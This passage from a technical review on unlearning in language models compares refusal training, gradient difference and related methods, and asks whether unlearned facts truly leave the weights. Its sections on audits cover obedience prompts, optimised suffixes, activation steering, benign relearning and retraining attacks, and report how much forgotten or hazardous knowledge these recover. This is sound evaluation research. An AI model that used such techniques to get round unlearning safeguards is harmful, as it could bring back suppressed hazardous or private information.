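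It is unclear whether the drop to 0.72 happened only at the first token. The paper's formula takes an ordinary average of the token probabilities, whereas the TOFU measure it follows uses a geometric mean. If refusal training cut the probability of the first token in a 20-token answer from 0.99 to 0.001 and left the others at 0.99, the geometric mean would be 0.70, close to the measured value, but the ordinary average would be 0.94. If the researchers used the ordinary average, the later tokens must have lost probability too.

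The contrast was sharper for real people, whom Llama 3 8B had learned about in its original training. Refusal training cut the wording score for the 20 people targeted for unlearning from 0.81 to 0.002, but the probability of the true answers fell only from 0.39 to 0.37. Gradient difference lowered that probability to zero.

Yuan and colleagues don't think unlearning should aim to imitate a retrained model. When they asked GPT-4o to judge the answers of a model trained without the forgotten authors, it classed 74% as hallucinations, meaning direct answers that contradicted the facts. They argue that hallucinations could harm the person who asked to be forgotten, and that a model should avoid the topic or admit ignorance. Refusal may therefore be better for users, even though a retrained model would seldom refuse.

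### Refusals spread to retained questions

Both methods also affect retained questions, because these resemble the forgotten ones. Gradient ascent lowers the probability of correct answers to similar questions, while refusal training raises the probability of declining to answer them. After refusal training on 5% of the TOFU authors, the replies to retained questions contained almost none of the correct wording, yet the correct answers still had a probability of 0.74. The same happened with real people similar to the forgotten ones, for whom the wording score fell from 0.78 to 0.002 while the probability of the true answers rose slightly, from 0.34 to 0.36.

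The ordinary retain term trains the model to give the correct answer to a retained question, but it doesn't specifically penalize refusal. It may also correct refusals only weakly because it averages the loss over the answer's tokens. If the model favors a refusal at the first token of a 20-token answer, that affects only one of the 20 losses in the average.

As a remedy, Yuan and colleagues replace the retain term with an answer-preservation loss. For each retained question, let a be the probability of the correct answer and r the probability of a randomly chosen refusal. The loss is

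L = −(1/β) log σ(−β log(r/a))

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) and β is 0.1. A training step then raises log a and lowers log r, both with the weight

W = 1 / (1 + (a/r)^β)

W is about 0.09 when the correct answer is ten billion times as likely as the refusal, 0.5 when they are equally likely, and 0.91 when the refusal is ten billion times as likely. (Such ratios are realistic for whole sentences, whose probabilities multiply over many tokens.) The correction therefore grows as the refusal becomes more likely relative to the correct answer. The part of the correction that lowers r is gradient ascent on refusals, applied only to retained questions.

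When the model had to forget 5% of the authors, this raised the wording score on retained questions from 0.01 to 0.76. The forgotten answers still had a probability of 0.71, so the refusals became more selective but the facts did not become less likely. Gu and colleagues used the same combination for their refusal training.

When the researchers unlearned TOFU's fictional authors in successive batches of 10%, the model kept answering questions from the retain set, but its general knowledge score had collapsed by the time 90% of the authors had been unlearned. Adding unrelated instruction data to the shrinking retain set largely prevented the collapse.

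Refusal training can do less damage than gradient difference. In the experiment on real people, accuracy on a set of short trivia questions fell from 51% to 25% after refusal training, to 34% after refusal training with answer preservation, and to 7% after gradient difference.

### Prompts that get around a refusal

If a refusal only blocks the start of a reply, a prompt that discourages refusing should bring the answer back. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Machine Unlearning Truly Remove Model Knowledge?*, using facts about real people from RWKU. They tried to recover the answers through what they call "audits", and scored each reply by its overlap with the true answer. The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B after it had unlearned facts about 30 people. The original model scored 0.794.

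| Audit | Refusal training | Gradient ascent | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.456 | 0.274 | 0.869 | 0.588 |
| Instruction to play an obedient agent | 0.805 | 0.157 | 0.861 | 0.610 |
| Related questions with their answers | 0.804 | 0.024 | 0.812 | 0.673 |
| Related questions, with names masked | 0.779 | 0.014 | 0.800 | 0.646 |
| All three combined | 0.778 | 0.057 | 0.804 | 0.639 |
| Optimised suffix of ordinary tokens | 0.399 | 0.405 | 0.746 | 0.423 |
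| Optimised suffix of artificial token vectors | 0.664 | 0.437 | 0.792 | 0.501 |
| Altered internal activations | 0.525 | 0.538 | 0.941 | 0.488 |

Instructing the refusal-trained model to obey raised its score from 0.456 to 0.805, slightly above the original model's. Similarly, Gu and colleagues' refusal-trained Llama 3 dropped about two thirds of its refusals when they asked whether it was sure.

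The same instruction lowered the gradient-ascent model's score, and worked examples reduced it almost to zero. The longer prompts may simply have made a damaged model incoherent. Other audits recovered some knowledge. For the audit of internal activations, the researchers added random noise to the person's name, recorded the resulting change in activations, and added that change back while the model wrote its answer. This nearly doubled the gradient-ascent model's score, to 0.538. Gradient ascent had left some of the knowledge in the model, but it was harder to recover with a prompt.

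Sampling gave a similar result. The researchers drew 50 varied replies to each question and kept the one closest to the correct answer. These best replies scored an average of 0.922 for refusal training, 0.566 for gradient ascent and 0.957 for the original model. Picking the best reply this way requires already knowing the answer, but the correct wording was still among the refusal-trained model's likely outputs.

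Refusal training did not always score best before auditing, though Chen and colleagues describe it as the best method. Gradient ascent had a lower (better) score with 30 people to forget, and DPO, which here trained the model to prefer invented answers, had a lower score with 10 or 20. Much of the rest of the RWKU comparison is of little use because the unlearning failed. With 10 people, neither refusal training nor gradient ascent brought Llama 3 below its original score. Every unlearned version of Phi-3-mini, a smaller model, scored above the original, perhaps because the measure favours longer replies.

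The audit didn't include gradient difference on RWKU. On TOFU, with two authors to forget and only 16 questions, gradient difference lowered the score from 0.726 to 0.525, and the audited scores ranged from 0.363 to 0.568. Refusal training on ten authors lowered the score from 0.732 to 0.212, and no audit raised it above 0.317. So the obedience instruction that worked so well on real people had little effect here. Chen and colleagues say the benchmarks' results differ because on TOFU the developer can train on the same material from which the model learned the facts.

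### Refusals in reasoning models

A reasoning model writes out its intermediate steps before it answers, so a developer must decide where to put the refusal. *R-TOFU* (Yoon, Jeung and No, 2025) added reasoning to the TOFU questions, trained an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on them, and tried three forms of refusal training. The first replaced only the final answer, the second replaced both the reasoning and the answer with "I don't know", and the third used new reasoning that became gradually more uncertain and ended in a refusal.

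They scored forgetting in the answers and in the reasoning from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).

| Training | 1% to forget: answers | 1% to forget: reasoning | 10% to forget: answers | 10% to forget: reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal in the answer only | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.01 |
| Short refusal in both | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Uncertain reasoning, then refusal | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.18 |
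| Gradient difference on the answer | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.54 | 0.15 |
| Gradient difference on the reasoning | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Gradient difference on both | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.36 |

With 1% of the authors to forget, training the model to refuse only in its answer scored highest for forgetting answers and lowest for forgetting reasoning. The model could therefore work through the forgotten facts and then say that it didn't know. With 10%, the method's reasoning score was again the lowest, but its answer score fell to 0.26, less than half that of gradient difference on the answer. The reasoning scores were low because the researchers excluded the reasoning from the loss. Gradient difference had a similar weakness when applied only to the answer.

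Writing the uncertainty into the reasoning gave refusal training its best balance between forgetting and general usefulness when 1% of the authors had to be forgotten. That advantage disappeared at 10%, where gradient difference on the reasoning averaged 0.45 across the two measures, against 0.40 for refusal training.

The researchers also forced the model, when it replied, either to leave its reasoning empty or to replace it with a short statement that it could answer without much thought. By the fourth pass through the training data, the model with short refusals in both places seemed to have forgotten the answers completely in normal use. With its reasoning cut short, it still gave much of the wording it had seemed to forget.

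The position of the refusal explains this well. Training placed the refusal at the start of the reasoning, and the forced text skipped that position, so the model answered from a context where it had never learned to refuse. But forgetting was also slower with most of the other methods under these settings, so the leak isn't unique to refusals.

### Refusals across languages

A refusal that depends on the wording of the question might not carry over to another language. In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen 2.5 7B about the TOFU authors in one of five languages. They then trained it to refuse questions about 1% of those authors, in one language at a time. Their DPO objective treated the refusal as the preferred answer and the truth as the rejected one, so unlike plain refusal training, it also directly lowers the likelihood of the true answer.

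The table shows how refusal training in each language changed the score, out of 100, on questions in the language the model learned the facts in.

| Language of the facts | Score before | Refusals in English | In Chinese | In German | In Russian | In Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93 | −90 | −7 | −17 | −13 | −16 |
| Chinese | 82 | 0 | −77 | +2 | +2 | +6 |
| German | 90 | −41 | −3 | −86 | −10 | −8 |
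| Russian | 95 | −10 | −6 | −11 | −90 | −3 |
| Turkish | 99 | −55 | −17 | −29 | −16 | −95 |

Training a model to refuse in the original language removed nearly all correct answers, but training it to refuse in another language usually left most of them. English refusals transferred most strongly to German and Turkish, which share an alphabet with English. The Turkish result is surprising because that model scored only 11 when asked in English, yet training it to refuse in English lowered its Turkish score by 55 points.

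Xiang and colleagues think the model could understand the English questions but not express the answers in English. It scored 33 points higher when told to answer English questions in Turkish, which supports this view. A refusal lowers the score in the same way as a wrong answer, so the score doesn't show whether the habit of refusing transferred or the fact became less accessible.

Much of the loss could be reversed without training the unlearned model further. The researchers trained a second copy to refuse questions about different authors and measured how this shifted its activations. They then subtracted the average shift from the unlearned model's activations at three consecutive layers while it answered. This recovered about 50% of the unlearned knowledge in Qwen and 90% in Gemma 2 9B, while random shifts recovered much less.

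The researchers estimated the shift without using the forgotten authors, so the recovered answers must have come from the weights. But they tuned the strength of the correction on the forgotten questions, so these figures estimate the most an attacker could recover. They report similar transfer and recovery for gradient ascent and NPO, and cite Lu and Koehn (2025), who found similar transfer between languages with gradient difference. This kind of reversibility therefore doesn't distinguish refusal training from methods that lower the fact's likelihood.

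### Does the true answer keep its lead?

Under the logit rule, refusal training should preserve the ranking of the true answer and the wrong ones, while gradient ascent directly reduces the true answer's lead. When answers are full sentences, training the model to refuse makes the opening words they share less likely. This lowers the probabilities of right and wrong answers by about the same factor, so their ratio should hardly change.

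Yuan and colleagues' results don't clearly confirm this. They used the truth ratio to calculate a gap score that is 0 when right and wrong answers are equally likely and approaches 1 as either becomes much more likely than the other.

| Facts to forget | Gradient difference | Refusal training | Refusal training with answer preservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of TOFU authors | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
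| 5% of TOFU authors | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| 10% of TOFU authors | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Real people (0.61 before unlearning) | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

Only the 10% task shows the expected pattern, a much smaller gap after gradient difference. For real people, both methods narrowed the gap by about the same amount, so refusal training also reduced the true answer's lead. The score also doesn't show which answer is ahead, so the 0.57 after gradient difference could mean that the true answers still led or that they had fallen below the wrong ones, as in anti-knowledge.

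Multiple-choice tests measure the true answer's lead more directly, because the model must rank that answer above its rivals. Their results also conflict. Gu and colleagues' refusal-trained Llama 3 kept nearly all its accuracy on the biology questions, but the one in the six-model project lost about half. Refusal training can leave the lead almost unchanged, depending on how the developer carries it out.

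## How much of the fact can further training bring back?

Deeb and Roger designed a test to distinguish removing a fact from suppressing it. They found that after unlearning with gradient difference, further training brings back most of the facts a model learned in its original training, but few of the facts that researchers had added shortly before unlearning.

### Training on some facts to recover others

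For each of four datasets, Deeb and Roger unlearned 785 facts in Llama 3 8B. They then trained the unlearned model on 628 of these facts (T) and tested it on the other 157 (V). Training on T may uncover the facts in V if unlearning only hid them, but not if it removed them.

The test works only if the facts are independent, meaning nobody could work out a fact in V from the facts in T. Knowing that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975, for example, doesn't help anyone guess when Pac-Man came out. If the facts were related, a high score on V might just mean that training on T had taught the answers again. The original WMDP questions have this problem. Two of them ask about the purpose of the same program in a 2014 Jeep, so training on one teaches the other. Deeb and Roger removed questions that resembled each other or tested a skill, which cut the biology and cybersecurity sets from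 3,260 questions to 785.

Two other datasets also covered facts from pretraining, the model's original training. One had questions about the years of 20th-century events. The other was MMLU regrouped into ten broad categories, with four in T, one in V and five to retain. The fourth paired random names with random birth years, and the researchers first had to teach the model these pairs by fine-tuning, a round of extra training.

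Deeb and Roger compared gradient difference with RMU and with a method that trains the model on false statements made from the wrong answer options. All three methods used plain sentences for unlearning, but the retraining and the test used multiple-choice questions. Deeb and Roger retrained for six passes through T at each of six learning rates and kept the best score. Keeping the best score favours the attacker, which makes sense because one successful recovery is enough to show that the weights still held the facts.

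They summarise each result as a recovery rate:

Recovery rate = (accuracy on V of the unlearned model after training on T) / (accuracy on V of the original model after training on T)

Even if unlearning removes the facts completely, the recovery rate stays above zero because the model can guess. If the original model scores 65% on four-option questions, a model that knows none of the answers scores 25%, a recovery rate of 38%. A recovery rate of 88% means an accuracy of about 57%, which is four fifths of the way from guessing to the original score.

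### Facts from pretraining came back

When unlearning had lowered accuracy on retained questions by no more than 5%, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method on all three sets of pretrained facts. Before the retraining, gradient difference had lowered accuracy on the facts it was meant to remove, so an experimenter who tested the model only then would have thought it worked. Each accuracy comes from two runs of 157 questions, so its sampling error is up to about 5.5 points.

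These models had kept their other abilities, so the retraining can't have worked mainly by repairing a broken model. Such repair could explain why the gradient-difference model recovered after mathematics training, because that model was badly damaged.

When Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU until accuracy on retained questions had fallen to 25%, training on T still restored most of the years. Retraining often worked even after unlearning with no retain term. This suggests that the facts were recoverable for some reason other than the retain term limiting the unlearning.

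### Newly taught birthdays mostly did not

On the birthdays, the recovery rate was below 35% for gradient difference and for training on false statements, but it stayed high for RMU. In a related experiment, Deeb and Roger trained the original model until it knew about 98% of the birthdays. If it knew as many here, a recovery rate of 35% would mean an accuracy of 34%, which is not far above guessing. By this test, gradient difference may have removed most of the birthdays.

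Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes, which are easier to reverse. The lack of varied wording may also matter, since the model learned these birthdays from a few fixed sentences that the forget set could cover completely. Nobody has tested which explanation is right, and the result comes from a single dataset.

In the first version of the paper, from October 2024, further training did recover the birthdays. A reviewer then asked about duplicate names, and the researchers found that some names in the dataset appeared more than once with different birthdays. After they replaced the duplicates, further training no longer recovered the birthdays.

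The corrected result affects how much weight to give to TOFU, as researchers also use fine-tuning to teach models its facts about fictional authors. Deeb and Roger recommend testing unlearning on pretrained facts as well, because success on fine-tuned facts may not carry over to them. Chen and colleagues' audits fit this advice, since they recovered less from models that had unlearned TOFU's fictional authors than from models that had unlearned real people.

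To check whether the test was simply bad at recovering birthdays, Deeb and Roger built a model that they knew still contained them after unlearning. They trained it on the birthdays while freezing the second half of its layers, so all the new information went into the first half. They then froze the first half and ran gradient difference on the second, so the unlearning couldn't change the weights that stored the birthdays.

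They also put other people's birthdays in the retain set, to stop the model from hiding all birthdays. After many attempts, they got a model that scored 35% on the forgotten birthdays and 82% on the retained ones. Training on T quickly raised the score on the held-out forgotten birthdays to 83%.

This experiment shows that gradient difference can suppress a fact while leaving it in the weights, and that retraining can expose the suppression even when the model has to hide some people's birthdays and not others'. The failure to recover the ordinary birthdays is therefore stronger evidence that they were removed. But the researchers artificially forced this model to hide facts, and they say it is unclear whether the result applies to more natural cases. A failed recovery also still doesn't prove removal because, as they warn, facts may be hidden in separate places.

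### What "closer to refusal training" means

Fabien Roger described current unlearning techniques as "much closer to refusal training than to information removal". His comparison is about how much knowledge remains in the weights, so it doesn't conflict with Gu and colleagues' finding that models almost never decline to answer after gradient difference. Deeb and Roger didn't count refusals, and their test questions gave the model no way to decline, so a model that invents a wrong year can get the same score as one that would otherwise say "I don't know".

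Refusal training leaves most of the knowledge in place, and the retraining experiments show that gradient difference does too, at least for pretrained facts. A model trained with gradient difference can therefore retain about as much knowledge as a refusal-trained model while giving very different answers.

Deeb and Roger's three methods did not include refusal training, so Roger was comparing their results with what he expected refusal training to leave behind. He also made the claim before the correction to the birthdays, when no method came close to halving the held-out score after retraining on any dataset. The claim still fits the pretrained facts, but gradient difference now looks closer to removal on the birthdays.

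### Could the test be teaching the answers?

Feng and colleagues warn, based on several experiments, that some recovery tests add new information to a model. In one experiment, they trained Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU existed, on 100 to 500 multiple-choice questions about the authors described in TOFU. Its accuracy on other TOFU questions then rose significantly, even though it had no earlier knowledge of these authors to recover. In an unlearned model, the same rise would have looked like recovered knowledge.

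It is unclear what the model learned. Feng and colleagues blame accidental correlations in the dataset. The dataset has ten questions for each author, so unless they split it by author, some training and test questions were about the same people. The model may also have learned how to answer multiple-choice questions, or how to spot the invented wrong options. Any of these would spoil a recovery test that used the same questions.

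They raise a similar objection to optimised prompts, in which a search program looks for a string of tokens that makes an unlearned model answer correctly. Łucki and colleagues found such a string of 100 tokens, and it raised accuracy on WMDP's biology questions to nearly 55%. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the string can carry

100 × log₂(32,000) ≈ 1,500 bits

The right answers to 55% of about 1,300 four-option questions amount to

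1,300 × log₂(4) × 0.55 ≈ 1,430 bits

The calculation shows that a prompt could in principle hold all the answers this one produced, but it is weak evidence that this one did. The search had access to the answers to fewer than ten questions, so it could not have written a thousand others into the prompt.

To support the objection, Feng and colleagues overtrained a small Llama model on the WMDP biology test and searched for a prompt that worked well on that model. The same prompt raised the ordinary version's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%. The prompt may have carried over information from the overtrained model, as they suggest, but it may also have helped the ordinary model use knowledge it already had, since that model had not undergone unlearning.

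Deeb and Roger address the worry about re-teaching by using independent facts. To check that this worked, they took a model that had never seen the birthdays and trained it on T. Its best score on V was 31.2%, about six points above guessing. Even that gap may be luck, because the best of several dozen attempts on a few hundred questions will usually beat the average by a few points.

This check covers only the birthdays, though. Llama 3 had already learned the other facts in pretraining, so there was no version without them to test. After gradient difference, the birthdays stayed lost, and the facts that came back were ones whose independence had been argued for but not tested. Still, any leak would have to be very large to explain the results, and it is hard to see how the dates of several hundred events could teach a model the dates of 157 unrelated ones.

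Feng and colleagues quote a result from Łucki and colleagues that also counts against the idea that further training re-teaches the facts, at least for RMU. RMU had lowered accuracy on the biology questions from 64.4% to 29.9%. Training on just five examples from the retain set raised it to 62.4%, though five examples can't contain the answers to more than a thousand questions.

Feng and colleagues found that recovery also depends on how the experimenter reads the answer, a problem that using independent facts doesn't solve. After further training, their unlearned models regained most of their accuracy when the researchers compared the probabilities of the letters A to D. The models showed no similar recovery when the researchers compared the probabilities of the answers' wording, particularly after NPO. With the optimised prompt, accuracy was 53.9% by letter but only 26.3% when the model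 had to write the answer.

Deeb and Roger also used multiple-choice questions, so their recovery rates may overstate how much an attacker could get the model to write. But multiple-choice questions are enough to test whthe facts were removed. If the options don't give the answer away, a model that picks the right letter far more often than chance must retain some trace of the facts, even if it doesn't write them out when asked.

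### Related text brings back more

An attacker can use text about the same subject instead of unrelated facts. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained unlearned models on such text with the answers left out, which they call benign relearning.

One experiment used ten TOFU authors whom Phi-1.5 had learned about and then forgotten through gradient ascent. For each author, the researchers chose one book, removed every question that mentioned it, and trained the model on some of the remaining questions. One author had written "Promise by the Seine" and "Le Petit Sultan". The unlearned model gave the second title as "Tensor Law", but after training on questions that mentioned only the first book, it again answered "Le Petit Sultan", an invented title it could hardly have guessed.

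This worked for more than 70% of the titles after light unlearning, and for fewer after heavier unlearning. So fine-tuned facts can survive gradient ascent too, which makes the lost birthdays harder to interpret. Hu and colleagues' training text named the same authors, while Deeb and Roger's said nothing about the people in V. Related text might have recovered some of the birthdays, or gradient difference might have removed them.

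Hu and colleagues also tested gradient difference on hazardous knowledge in Zephyr-7B. They did the unlearning with LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. They then trained the model on general paragraphs about 15 of the topics. The paragraphs were based on public articles and did not directly answer the test questions. Another language model graded the answers to 70 open-ended questions on a scale from 1 to 10.

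| Unlearning method | Before unlearning | After unlearning | After relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 5.92 | 1.67 | 5.20 |
| Gradient difference | 5.92 | 1.09 | 5.20 |
| NPO | 5.92 | 1.00 | 5.08 |

These grades come from written answers, so the recovery isn't limited to picking letters on a multiple-choice test. But a grade for answer quality also rises when a model merely becomes fluent again, and the unlearned model's sample answer about influenza was mostly broken fragments. The three methods ended up nearly equal, although they differ in how strongly they lower the likelihood.

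Restored fluency less easily explains the results of a test on a *Harry Potter* novel. The researchers trained a Llama 2 chat model to memorise an excerpt, used gradient ascent to unlearn it, and then trained the model on general facts about the main characters. After this last step, the model's continuations of passages from the excerpt became much closer to the original text, and some matched it word for word. The character facts contained none of the excerpt, so the exact wording must have come from the weights.

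Hu and colleagues think that related text works because gradient ascent lowers the probability of each token without breaking the links between tokens. They tested this with lists of common first names in which the pair "Anthony Mark" appeared repeatedly. They trained a Llama 2 model to memorise the lists, then made it unlearn them until it never produced the pair. Next they trained it on the parts of the lists that end at "Anthony", so this last round of training never included "Mark" after "Anthony". The table shows how often the pair returned.

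| Steps of relearning | Pair appeared once in the original lists | 3 times | 5 times | 7 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0% | 1% | 2% | 8% |
| 12 | 0% | 1% | 17% | 48% |
| 17 | 0% | 23% | 97% | 100% |

Frequent repetition made a pair much easier to recover, and a pair that had appeared only once never came back. This agrees with Krishnan and colleagues' finding that frequent facts are harder to unlearn. It may also help explain why Deeb and Roger could recover well-known dates but not birthdays.

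Less related text restored the pair less often. Gibberish and Japanese text ending in "Anthony" each restored it in 9% of cases, and a list of women's names restored it in 20%.

### Matching a retrained model is not enough

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) showed that a model's weights can still hold the information it was supposed to lose even when its outputs almost perfectly match those of a retrained reference model.

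In one experiment, researchers trained a small language model on equal amounts of English and Korean, and a reference model on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to give the same probabilities as the reference model on both languages, until the two behaved almost identically. When they trained both models on Korean, the bilingual model relearned it much faster than the reference model learned it.

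They also trained a third model to imitate the reference, this time starting from random weights. It learned Korean about as slowly as the reference. The two imitators had nearly the same outputs, so the difference in how fast they learned Korean must come from what the first one's weights had kept. An experiment that tried to keep addition and subtraction but remove multiplication and division showed the same pattern.

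This test differs from Deeb and Roger's because the further training taught the forgotten skill itself. Deeb and Roger criticise tests of relearning speed for lacking a reliable baseline, since it is hard to say how fast is too fast, but here the reference model provides one. However, the experiment concerns whole skills, and its result may not hold to the same degree for single facts, because a language has far more internal structure than a founding year.

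Lee and colleagues also drew a remedy from the third model and tested it on gradient difference, RMU and a method that makes outputs on the data to be forgotten as uncertain as possible. They first unlearned a model in the usual way and then distilled it, training a new network, starting from random weights, to reproduce the unlearned model's output probabilities. The new network relearned the lost skills much more slowly than the unlearned model did, and sometimes nearly as slowly as a model that had never seen the data to be forgotten.

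Distillation trains a new network to copy the unlearned model's output probabilities, so it leaves behind knowledge that the model contains but no longer shows in its outputs. It could also pass on anti-knowledge. If gradient difference has made the true answer abnormally unlikely, the new network will copy that low probability too. Lee and colleagues didn't test for this.

Distilling into a completely new network is expensive. A cheaper version starts from a damaged copy of the unlearned model:

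Starting weights = (1 − s) × unlearned weights + s × β × random noise

Here s sets how much of the old model to discard, and β sets the strength of the noise. A higher s slowed relearning but required more distillation to repair the copy. At its strongest setting, the method matched a model retrained on filtered data while using 60–80% of the computation. On WMDP, with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, it also slowed relearning, but lowered the MMLU score by almost 5% and gave no clear advantage over other methods. Lee and colleagues blame the small amount of distillation data, about 0.015% of the original training data.

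### Why suppressed facts return so easily

If the knowledge stays in the weights, it may be because unlearning hardly changes them. *From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, 2025) studied this in image classifiers. After unlearning, accuracy on the forgotten images was around 50%, the same as for a model retrained without them. Further training on only the retained images raised the unlearned model's accuracy to nearly 100%, while the retrained model stayed at 50%. The retained images therefore couldn't have taught the classifier to recognize the forgotten ones.

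Siddiqui and colleagues found that they could predict resistance to relearning from two measures: the straight-line distance between the original and unlearned weights, and linear mode connectivity, which is whether the models along that line all work well. If they do, the unlearned model has plausibly stayed in the same region of good solutions as the original and can easily relearn the fact.

This suggests a trade-off between limiting damage to the model and making unlearning hard to reverse. NPO is popular because it does less damage than gradient ascent, and Zhang and colleagues proved that, in a simple model, it moves the weights far less. A method that stays closer to the original may also be easier to reverse. Hu and colleagues' grades don't show that NPO is easier to reverse than gradient ascent, but in their TOFU experiment, titles became harder to recover as unlearning moved the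 model further from the original.

In *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025) suggest another mechanism, in which ordinary unlearning makes the relevant circuits dormant. In hundreds of small experiments, almost all the unlearning methods they tried raised the loss on the forget set, but further training typically brought it straight back down. They hypothesize that this happens because a gradient can change a circuit only while the circuit affects the output. Once gradient ascent has switched a circuit off, more ascent does nothing to it, and training on forget data switches it on again. Their own method computes the unlearning gradient on a copy of the model that has just relearned the material, so that the circuits are active. This made relearning harder, and they suggest a test like Deeb and Roger's to determine whether the method removes the knowledge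 or only makes it harder to recover.

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, did use that test, on Llama 3.1 8B. They first used principal component analysis to find the directions in which the model's activations on the forget set vary most. A few dominant directions account for most of the variation, and many minor ones share the rest. Gradient ascent changed activations mostly along the dominant directions. Retraining often reversed more than 90% of those changes, but much less of the change along the minor directions.

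They explain this with a simplified model of training, in which the share of a change that n steps of retraining reverse is about

1 − exp(−c × σ² × n)

where σ² is the variance of the activations in that direction and c is a constant. If c × σ² × n = 3 for a dominant direction, retraining reverses 95% of the change. For a direction with a hundredth of the variance, it reverses only 3%.

Xiao and colleagues therefore modified unlearning to avoid the dominant directions. They got their best results by combining "MLP breaking", which pushes the outputs of certain layers away from their original values, with two additions. CIR strips the dominant directions from the gradient, and their own MCU strips them from the activations before computing the loss. The table gives percent accuracy on the held-out facts before and after retraining.

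| Method | Cybersecurity | Biology | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6 | 64.0 | 68.4 |
| RMU | 28.7, then 54.6 | 26.7, then 49.8 | 33.0, then 64.3 |
| MLP breaking | 27.3, then 55.8 | 29.9, then 58.8 | 27.0, then 51.5 |
| MLP breaking with CIR | 20.2, then 37.2 | 22.1, then 29.7 | 32.7, then 39.4 |
| MLP breaking with CIR and MCU | 25.9, then 31.6 | 22.8, then 26.4 | 25.9, then 30.9 |

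With both additions, the scores after retraining stayed close to guessing, and MMLU dropped by less than 1.5 points. Unlearning pretrained facts can therefore withstand this attack, even though such facts returned reliably in Deeb and Roger's experiments. But all the methods in the table act on internal activations, so this result doesn't extend to gradient difference, whose forget term is the gradient ascent that Xiao and colleagues found easy to reverse.

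These scores also don't establish that the facts were removed. According to Xiao and colleagues' formula, a change in a minor direction lasts because retraining reverses it slowly, which could happen whether the fact is gone or only blocked. They also designed the method to address the weakness that this test exploits. An attacker who knows which directions the method changed might recover more than one who only trains on other facts.

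## What do the model's probabilities and internal states still reveal?

An investigator can look for a forgotten fact without training the model further, either by checking how the model ranks the possible answers or by examining the activations it computes while answering. After gradient difference, the activations usually still carry part of the fact, and they carry more of it after plain refusal training. There is no good evidence yet on whether gradient ascent pushes true answers so low that their rank reveals them.

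### Anti-knowledge

An unlearned model can score below chance while its probabilities still reveal most of the correct answers. Suppose it answers 1,000 questions with four options each, and it ranks the true answer last on 700 of them and first, second and third on 100 each. Its accuracy is 10%, below the 25% expected from guessing, but picking the option it ranks last gives the right answer on 700 questions.

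We can measure what the ranking gives away by subtracting the remaining uncertainty from the two bits needed to identify one option in four:

2 + (0.7 log₂ 0.7 + 3 × 0.1 log₂ 0.1) ≈ 2 − 1.36 = 0.64 bits

A model that ranked the true answer first on 70% of the questions would reveal exactly as much. Under the mutual-information criterion, both models retain the fact.

The table compares this model with three others. The first column gives the shares of questions on which the true answer ranks first, second, third and last.

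| Rank of the true answer | Model's accuracy | Observer's best accuracy | Information in the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 25% | 25% | 0 bits |
| 10%, 10%, 10%, 70% | 10% | 70% | 0.64 bits |
| 0%, 33%, 33%, 33% | 0% | 33% | 0.42 bits |
| 25%, 0%, 0%, 75% | 25% | 75% | 1.19 bits |

A developer should therefore aim for chance accuracy, not zero, since a model with no trace of the fact will still rank the true answer first a quarter of the time by luck. The last row shows that chance accuracy isn't sufficient, because it only measures how often the true answer comes first.

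The gradient-difference models in the earlier experiments scored between 26% and 28% on WMDP's biology questions, so their accuracy shows no sign of anti-knowledge. This is weak evidence against it, because a model that always prefers the same letter also scores about 25%, whatever it has stored. When the forget set is ordinary prose, as it was for Fan and colleagues, gradient ascent lowers the likelihood of the wording and does not act on the answer letters. Anti-knowledge would therefore more likely appear in the probabilities of the written answers, but none of these experiments reports how often the true answer ranked last among them.

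### Membership scores far below one half

In *The Geometry of Ignorance*, Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026) made three chat models unlearn facts about Harry Potter, Star Wars and Shakespeare, one topic at a time. They then ran a membership test, an attempt to identify texts in the forget set from likelihoods alone. They scored 50 question-and-answer pairs about the forgotten topic and 50 about unrelated topics. The result is the probability that a random pair from the first group scores higher than a random pair from the second, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

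Gradient ascent had no retain term here. DPO used pairs from the retain set as the preferred answers, so it didn't train the model to refuse. The second column below measures overlap between the model's replies and the true answers. Each range covers nine runs.

| Training | Overlap with true answers | Membership score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.06–0.15 | 0.83–0.99 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.10–0.70 |
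| DPO | 0.00–0.12 | 0.86–1.00 |
| NPO | 0.09–0.20 | 0.75–0.94 |
| NPO with a retain term | 0.09–0.35 | 0.16–0.48 |

The paper defines the score in two contradictory ways, so the 0.10 after gradient ascent may not mean that forgotten answers have become abnormally unlikely. The score is based on the negative logarithm of the likelihood, so a high score should mean that the forgotten pairs are less likely than the others. But according to the paper, a score above 0.5 means they are more likely.

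Most of the numbers fit the first definition. DPO should make forgotten pairs less likely than retained ones, and its results reach 1.00. NPO with a retain term does the opposite. In seven of its nine runs, overlap with the true answers rose, once from 0.11 to 0.35, as if training had taught the model the forgotten material. The NPO loss printed in the paper has a minus sign in an exponent where the original method has none, so minimising it would raise the likelihood of the forget set. The sign could be a misprint, but the rising overlap suggests that the error may also be in the code.

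Gradient ascent fits the second definition better. However, the models unlearned this way no longer produced any of the true wording, and in such badly damaged models the order of the likelihoods may depend on something as trivial as answer length.

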